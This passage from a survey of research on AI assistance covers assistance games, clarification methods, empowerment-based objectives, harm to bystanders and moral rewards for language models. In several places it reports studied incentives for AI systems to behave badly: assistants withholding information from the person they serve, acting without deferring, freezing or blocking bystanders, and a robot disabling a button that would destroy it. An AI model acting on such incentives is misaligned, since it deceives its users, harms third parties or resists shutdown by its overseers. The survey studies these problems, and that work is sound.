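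An assistant that assumes the person's actions are very noisy learns little from them, and at β = 0 it learns nothing. In a simulated navigation task, the robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. When it expected nearly perfect behaviour, it predicted the same route for many different goals, so the demonstrator could not show which goal was right.

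An assistant that overrates a weak person's judgement misreads what they want, but rating it accurately gives the assistant less reason to defer to them. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 95% sure an action is good, and knows that the person errs 30% of the time, will act without waiting.

A person can also fail to correct an assistant without making any mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. They start with a tower of two blocks. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. The shape can be low, with both new blocks beside the tower, or tall, with one beside it and one on top.

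Suppose the person wants the low shape but the robot starts out 80% sure they want the tall one. The person places a block beside the tower. Someone building the low shape would always do this, and someone building the tall shape alone would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = ⅓, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own beside the tower, which also completes the tall shape. Once the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person cannot correct the robot in time.

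Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses with the robot's response in mind. A block beside the tower then signals the low shape, and a block on top signals the tall one. They prove that this works from any starting belief, in games where the person loses nothing by signaling clearly, if the person is rational enough. But someone who wanted the tall shape and started beside the tower without meaning to signal anything would now get the low shape. The results are calculations for the block task and do not show how well ordinary people would manage with such a robot.

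### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

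PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint places many wrong blocks at first, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but it meant the two players no longer shared a reward. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

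AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. This kind of search requires predicting what will happen next and how good it will be, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each space, what the person will do next, which actions are promising, and how much reward will follow. The search uses these predictions to choose actions, and training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and what actually happened. In tests on new houses, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

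The assistant also needed simulated people to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with several models of human behaviour. Models trained to maximise reward finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models that only imitated the recordings finished at most 41%, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75% and predicted people's actions fairly well.

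They used this human model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a person would build next, much like code autocomplete. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
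| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the assistant that imitated an expert, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

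This is good evidence that the method can work with people it wasn't trained on. But the participants had an exact blueprint, so they always knew what they wanted. The assistant was also less helpful than a skilled human, so the study does not test an assistant that is far more capable than the person it serves.

### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the same idea to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which knew the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a similar setup and takes the users' goals from real conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask about details that a simulated user has left out, then tests them with real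 users, measuring the quality of the result and the effort it takes.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that needs no extra training. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve the result. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering.

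Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right result is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and the user loses 0.1 by having to answer a question. Acting at once on the likelier reading is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. If the user could instead correct a wrong result afterwards, losing only 0.2, acting first would be worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92 on average, and the assistant would act.

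Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on planning household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users. On a separate task with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers, without checking whether they had understood the question. Greater ability to reason does not by itself make an assistant more likely to consult the user.

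In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who meet repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. Their algorithms guarantee that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which demands a lot of the weaker party, and it assumes that the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect what the person wants.

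### When the assistant knows more

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

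| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running it averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goals should run the code without asking half the time.

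If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it observes, the other can safely make all the decisions. But a strong assistant may well know more than a weak person could take in, so full communication may not be possible. With limited communication, the assistant may defer less than with none. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can also reduce deference, and an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

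An assistant may even have a reason to hide information. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2 or 6 units, with equal probability, and the person has a β of 1. If the person learns the exact difference, they choose B by mistake 12% of the time when it is 2 and 0.2% of the time when it is 6, an average of about 6%. If they know only that the average difference is 4, they make this mistake 1.8% of the time and lose less overall. An assistant that wants the best result for this person would therefore withhold the exact difference.

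*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that this incentive and others can arise. For instance, if a person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may hide something to learn their preferences from what they choose. That incentive disappears if the person can state their preferences directly. The paper also shows that hiding information need not give the person false beliefs, provided they know the assistant's policy. A weak agent is unlikely to know a much stronger agent's policy that well.

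### Several people with conflicting goals

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one assistant serves several people who may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that these people may have reason to mislead the assistant. Suppose a robot can do only one of two jobs, one worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben, the other worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If the robot maximises the sum of their payoffs, it does Ben's job, unless Ana convinces it that hers is worth 6 to her.

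Gibbard's theorem, from social choice theory, shows how general the problem is. Roughly, when a group chooses among more than two outcomes, any method that doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes reward strategic behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) responds by having people work for themselves first while the robot watches. Ana can still pretend to have different preferences, but only by doing less valuable work. A version of this method makes honest behaviour the best choice for each person, whatever the others do.

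Without a method designed to ensure this, a capability gap might weaken the deterrent. In the office-supplies example, a person risks at most two items' worth of their own work to influence a robot that makes 90 or 100. Honesty also doesn't guarantee everyone a share. The robot helps Ben but not Ana, just as the weak agent got no apples when the strong one maximised the sum.

### What a shared reward assumes

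An assistance game with one person rules out exploitation by definition, because the assistant's reward is the person's reward and it cannot gain by leaving them worse off. It can still harm the person by misunderstanding them, as in most of the problems above. But the definition doesn't explain how to train an assistant that has this reward. In Minecraft, the software calculated the reward from the blueprint. REVOIR uses a language model's estimate of how well a result fits the user's intent. That estimate is another stand-in for the person's welfare, so an assistant trained on it could still gain at their expense.

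*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that people may not have a single reward function to discover. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. In an assistance game, the assistant can be unsure whether someone cares more about their career or their family, but it cannot consider that the two may have no common scale. It would treat the person's hesitation as noise or missing information and keep trying to estimate how much they value each.

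The objection is weaker for narrow tasks where the person's goal is clear, such as building from a blueprint. For broader help, a designer might have the assistant protect the person's options without inferring their goals. Neither approach automatically protects bystanders, whose interests the person may not share.

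## Helping by protecting another agent's options

A strong agent can help a weak one without knowing what the weak one wants. In the same way, a person can help a stranger by holding a door open without knowing where the stranger is going, because an open door is useful on the way to many places. Several training methods apply this principle by rewarding the strong agent for keeping many futures open to the weak one. The strong agent therefore doesn't have to infer the weak agent's goal, which it would have to do in an assistance game.

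A familiar worry about AI is that capable agents with very different goals might all seek resources and freedom of action, because these help with almost any goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, apply the same reasoning to the agent that needs help, and conclude that giving it more options will probably be useful to it. They rely on an earlier theorem that, in environments with certain symmetries, an action leading to a larger set of possible futures is the best choice for more reward functions than an action leading to a smaller set. The theorem averages over many goals, so it doesn't guarantee that more options will help an agent with one particular goal.

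### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to increase the choice of another agent, which they call the leader. Their simplest measure, *discrete choice*, is the number of different states the leader could be in after *n* steps. *Entropic choice* also takes into account how likely each state is. If the leader ends up in state *s* with probability *p*(*s*), its entropic choice is

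H = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

*Immediate choice* applies the same formula to the leader's next action. It is much faster to compute, but it assumes different actions always lead to different states and ignores everything after the next step.

Suppose the leader can reach four rooms within three steps, so its discrete choice is 4. If it is equally likely to end up in each, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it goes to one room 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, its entropic choice is 1.36 bits, equivalent to about 2.6 equally likely rooms.

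Both entropies depend on what the leader tends to do. A leader's immediate choice is close to zero if it nearly always walks straight to an apple, and high if it wanders. In principle, a helper could therefore raise its score by keeping the leader undecided, although Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report this. The state includes both agents' positions, so a helper could also raise the entropy by moving around at random. The researchers prevent this by calculating the leader's choice with the helper's actions taken as given.

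### Doors, apples and a game of tag

In the first test, a closed door separated the leader from an apple. The door opened only while the helper stood on a switch that the leader couldn't use. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first, then held its policy fixed while they trained the helper, which was rewarded only for how much choice the leader had. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards, it went to the switch and stayed there. When it looked only a short way ahead and gave later rewards little weight, it did nothing useful.

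The helper failed in a second layout, where the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. It only had to keep out of the way, but with a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, it stood in the entrance and blocked the leader. A corridor allows few moves, so blocking it kept the leader where it had more options, but also kept it from the apple. A longer horizon solved the problem, but a designer who didn't know about the apple could not have known that the shorter horizon was wrong.

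An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), was even more sensitive to the horizon. It opened the door only with a horizon of two to five steps, and kept the corridor clear only with a horizon of one or two steps. A helper trained directly on the leader's reward succeeded in both layouts.

The second environment was a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that moved at random, so it was a reasonable stand-in for the leader's success. The leader collected about as much with a helper trained to increase this measure as with one trained on the leader's reward.

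The third environment was a game of tag, in which three adversaries chased the leader and three helpers tried to protect it. The adversaries caught the leader least often when the helpers had trained on its immediate choice. These helpers even outperformed those that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas its reward changes mainly when an adversary catches it.

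In the foraging and tag experiments, the software calculated the leader's immediate choice directly from its policy. A helper outside a simulator would have to estimate that policy by watching the leader, and only the experiments in the small door and corridor layouts tested this.

Another experiment had no map. At each step, a helper received one unit of each of three resources to divide between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. When the helper divided them at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. With a helper trained on their choice, the failure rate fell to 7% or 8%, about the same as with a helper that knew what they wanted.

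### From choice to control

Measures of choice capture how varied an agent's outcomes are, regardless of what causes the variety. Suppose a weak agent tries to enter the left or the right room equally often, but a strong agent picks it up each time and drops it in one of them at random. The weak agent still ends up in each room half the time, so its entropic choice is 1 bit, even though its own actions don't affect which room it ends up in.

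Empowerment corrects this. It is the *mutual information* between an agent's actions *A* and a future state *S*, meaning how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the state:

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In the example with two rooms:

| How often the weak agent enters the room it chose | Variety of outcomes, H(*S*) | Uncertainty left, H(*S* \| *A*) | Empowerment |
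|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *potential empowerment* in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. *Effective empowerment*, the value under the agent's actual behaviour, is easier to estimate because a helper can observe what a person does but not everything that person could do.

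In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to maximise a person's effective empowerment, or how much the person's actions influence the future. Their method learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action. The more that knowing the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has and the higher the assistant's reward, which is zero if there is no improvement.

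Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and what people want. Write *E* for the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting less, and *J* for the person's average reward across all the goals they might have. Then

√*E* ≤ (β/e) · *J*

where β is the rationality parameter from the previous section and e is about 2.718. For a given β, a person with high empowerment must therefore have at least a certain average reward, and making *E* four times as large doubles this minimum.

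The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state can be reached, and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants to end up in some states, such as being locked in a cupboard. The average therefore includes many goals that nobody has, and the bound guarantees little for a person whose goal is unusual. The bound is also only a minimum, so an assistant could raise a person's empowerment without raising their reward.

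The method did well in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A model that imitated human players took the part of the person. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Trained on empowerment | Infers the person's reward | AvE | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
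| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. It followed the person's lead instead of finishing the quickest dish. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. The method also requires the assistant to see the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game.

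### Language models that leave decisions to people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that contains a wrong guess, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

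To find that point, they took existing programs and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%, and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. The first three together have a probability of 36%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 3.6%, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. This rule is only loosely related to empowerment. The connection is that predictable text can carry little information about the future, so a programmer who doesn't have to type it can focus on text that carries more.

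Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Fourteen (78%) said they preferred the trained one. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted 8.1% of them, against 6.2%. They also deleted less of the accepted text, but did not rate the trained assistant's suggestions as significantly more relevant. All the problems came from competitive programming, where the goal is unusually clear.

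Ordinary training may not produce this restraint. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which predicts the reply people would prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested one on 360 prompts written to draw out replies that could weaken a user's control over their own decisions or beliefs. The model sometimes favoured such replies even when harmless alternatives were available. The prompts were not typical of real use, but the result suggests that people's immediate approval is a poor guide to whether an assistant preserves their options.

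*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a language model agent's own empowerment from the text of its actions and observations. In two simple puzzles, the estimates ranked states in much the same order as exact calculations did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents with more empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. The method might also reveal when one language model is reducing another's control, but the paper did not test this.

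### Whose empowerment?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment behaves very differently from one that maximises another agent's. Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and the agents learned to make tools and build houses at night when enemies appeared. Where resources are limited, a strong agent that did this would leave less for a weak one.

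Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compared maximising one's own empowerment with maximising another agent's in a simulation of unequal agents. Two agents could each turn a pendulum, and an elastic cord joined the pendulums' tips. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong agent tended to hold its pendulum upright while the cord held the weak agent's down. When their strengths were similar, both could get their pendulums upright. If the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent needed much less strength to get its pendulum upright, and the stronger the right-hand agent was, the easier this became.

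Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 agents, in which 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained more control over its direction. The others gave up their own freedom of direction to make this possible, lining up with one another and moving the opposite way. These followers were rewarded for doing so, but a person who merely shares an environment with someone else's assistant has no say in whether they lose freedom in this way.

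### When helping one person disempowers another

Such a person is a *bystander*, a party affected by an AI agent that is serving someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to arrange their own work, even though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them.

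Yang and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment:

disempowerment = *J*_B(reference) − *J*_B(trained)

Here *J*_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the difference is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

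They also proved that the trained assistant must disempower the bystander if it chooses trade-offs so much more often than the reference assistant that the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains elsewhere. A trade-off here is an action that raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits outweigh gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's policy as well as the environment, so a doorway that an assistant could block is harmless if the assistant has no reason to block it.

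To find out how often the harm occurs, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals that move to a new place each time they reach them, and boxes can get in their way. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither received any reward connected with the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

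| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates ranged from 27% to 96%, so the harm did not depend on a few unlucky layouts. The harm took several forms. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.

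The two kinds of assistant differed most when they could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculation of empowerment already assumed that it would move at random. If this explanation is right, the bystander benefited from a detail of the calculation, and a different way of estimating empowerment might remove the benefit.

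Greater abilities did not always make the assistant more harmful. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate of harm fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when they could move any box rather than only adjacent ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help its user is less likely to get in someone else's way. The choice of objective mattered little for the two less capable assistants but a lot for the others. A more capable assistant is better at pursuing whatever its objective rewards, including actions that harm a bystander.

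The rates also depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count under the absence baseline used for the orchard, because the bystander would also have stayed in the corner with no assistant there. The figures therefore include both harming a bystander and failing to help one. In the last row of the table, an assistant acting at random would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes the baseline easier to beat and may partly explain the 27%.

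### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a player had to collect a key before its goal gave any reward. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It significantly increased the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's, so a user might prefer an assistant that doesn't protect the bystander.

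A plain sum also has the weakness it had as a welfare function: a large gain for one party can outweigh everything that another loses. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids this. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate *C*, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced for delay. They then define the person's power as

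*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum covers all the possible goals. A person who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Squaring makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The power of a whole group is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum now covers everyone in the group, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects people with little power.

Suppose a user and a bystander each have 1 bit, and an assistant can raise the user to 3 bits by taking away the bystander's only bit. The plain sum rises from 2 to 3, so an assistant maximising it would go ahead. With ξ = 1, *P* falls from 0 to −0.17, so an assistant maximising *P* would not. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss. With ξ = 3, the same is true even if seven other people would gain.

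Someone still has to choose ξ. Heitzig and Potham offer proofs and small worked cases, not experiments. One worrying result is that this objective can give a robot a reason to protect itself. Under most of the conditions they consider, the robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because losing its help for good would leave people with less power.

### Penalties for side effects

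Some older methods are designed to limit what an agent changes while it does its task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. Those tasks aren't known in advance, so the method treats every possible goal state as equally likely. Breaking a vase reduces this extra reward because it rules out every later task that involves an unbroken vase.

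This reward can backfire when people are present. If a person is about to eat an apple, the agent will lose the ability to do any task that needs the apple, so it has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing the outcome with that of a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the person would have eaten the apple anyway, the agent gains nothing by preserving it.

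However, these future tasks are the agent's own. A strong agent that can climb walls loses no tasks by building one, even if the wall shuts a weak agent out. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that research had dealt with single agents and their effects on the environment, and left settings with several agents as an open problem.

Yang and colleagues also identify a gap in penalties based on which states remain reachable. If an assistant carries a bystander around the map, the bystander may still reach every place it could before, but the assistant now decides where the bystander goes. The bystander's empowerment would fall, but the penalty would stay the same.

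*Be Considerate* (2021) comes closer to protecting a weak agent, because the learning agent takes into account the future welfare and agency of others in the environment. The designer chooses how much others count relative to the agent itself, and can weight people or groups differently. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent projects some of its own rewards onto others, so it doesn't have to know what they want. This works best when the agents have similar needs, but a strong agent's needs may differ from a weak one's.

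Penalizing an agent for side effects discourages harm, while rewarding it for the choices available to another agent also encourages it to help. In the door experiment, the door stays closed if the helper does nothing, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would give the helper no reason to open it. In the corridor, a penalty that counted the leader's future tasks would discourage the helper from blocking the entrance.

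### Options that people can't use or don't want

The main objection to all these methods is that having more options does not always make an agent better off. Some options are impossible to use. Too many can also make it harder to choose, as when a diner is worse off with a menu of a thousand dishes than with a menu of ten. A weak agent that plans poorly has more trouble than most in finding the option it wants.

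Heitzig and Potham have a good answer to this part of the objection, because their measure counts what a person would actually attain, mistakes included. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 chooses from a menu on which one option is worth 1 to them and the others nothing. Ignoring delay, their power varies with the length of the menu:

| Options offered | Chance of choosing the one they want | Power |
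|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

The best number of options to offer is about e^β − 1, which is 6.4 here. An assistant that only maximised potential empowerment would offer as many as it could.

The objection that people often want fewer options is harder to answer. Promises, careers and marriages all close off alternatives. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer places to choose from for a holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children. The helper that blocked the corridor made this mistake on a small scale.

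One reply is that being able to commit oneself is also an option. If an assistant refused every request for an irreversible action, people could not reach any goal that required one, which would be a loss of power by Heitzig and Potham's measure. In their analysis, the robot therefore asks for confirmation and eventually obeys. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses only 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay, the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts.

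Heitzig and Potham also suggest giving more weight to goals the person probably has. This would bring back some of the errors of assistance games, but the assistant would still protect other goals in case its guess was wrong. A designer could instead let the assistant pursue its task in any way that doesn't reduce the person's options without their agreement. The objection applies much less to this limit, because it gives the assistant no reason to press options on people who don't want them.

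A designer must also decide which options count. Ji and colleagues counted only what their agent was carrying, because an agent that sought control over its own health might have learned to make itself ill. But if the designer leaves out something a weak agent needs, a strong agent could take it away without affecting the measure.

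## Moral rewards and written principles for language models

To reward an agent for protecting someone's options, a designer first has to count those options. Many moral rules, such as not cheating someone who has dealt fairly with you, are easier to state than to quantify. Designers can teach a language model such a rule by turning it into a reward in a game, or by writing it in ordinary language and training the model to act on the text.

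### A moral reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They gave the model the payoffs and both players' last moves, with the moves labelled action1 and action2. They then asked it which action would earn the most points, even when the training reward was a moral one.

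The researchers compared four rewards. The *game* reward was the model's own points. The *deontological*, or duty-based, reward was −3 whenever the model defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The *utilitarian*, or welfare-based, reward was the sum of both players' points. The fourth combined the model's own points with the duty-based penalty.

Suppose the partner cooperated last time and does so again. The last column shows what would change if defecting earned the model 7 points instead of 4:

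| Reward | Cooperate | Defect (T = 4) | Defect (T = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Duty | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Welfare | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Game and duty | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All three moral rewards favour cooperation with the original payoffs, but only the pure duty reward does with the larger temptation. The welfare reward fails for the same reason that the plain sum gave the weak agent no apples, and the combined reward fails because a penalty of 3 is too small to offset a gain of 4. No temptation can outweigh the pure duty reward, but that reward gives the model no reason to earn any points.

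The models mostly learned what their rewards encouraged. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the model trained on the game reward learned to defect. The duty-trained model almost never defected against a cooperator, and the welfare-trained model learned to cooperate. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided defecting against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the game reward first and switched to a moral reward halfway through. These models partly unlearned their selfish play, and in later tests they played much like models trained only on moral rewards.

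The duty-based penalty could protect a weak agent where reciprocity can't. The designer sets it, so it applies whether or not the partner can retaliate. The rule always covers a partner that can only cooperate.

A partner that makes mistakes has less protection. If a weak agent defects by accident in one round out of five, the strong agent can defect without penalty just as often. In the tests after training, the duty-trained models mostly defected after a partner defected.

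### Does the lesson transfer?

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games, with the new labels action3 and action4. The partner moved at random, so it couldn't punish anyone. In that respect it resembled a weak agent, although the models weren't told this.

The duty-trained models almost always followed their rule in all five games. The welfare-trained models nearly always cooperated, even in a game where the pair would have earned more by defecting. They apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the pair's total earnings. Tennant and colleagues suggest this is because cooperation always produced the best total in the training game.

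The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, so part of what the models had learned was tied to the words action1 and action2. Outside a game, actions are not labelled as cooperation. A model that has learned not to defect against a cooperator would still have to recognise that hiding a fault from a trusting buyer is a kind of defection.

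The rewards also require different information. The welfare reward needs both players' payoffs, whereas the duty reward needs only the partner's last move.

Later work used other training methods and wider tests. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes a 2025 experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of two imaginary players. One was purely selfish, and the other was *homo moralis*, an economic model of someone who also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. In Tennant and colleagues' game, if this player gives that consideration a weight of κ and its partner cooperates, defecting is worth (1 − κ) × 4 + κ × 1 = 4 − 3κ. Cooperating is worth 3, so the player cooperates when κ is above one third, whether or not the partner can retaliate.

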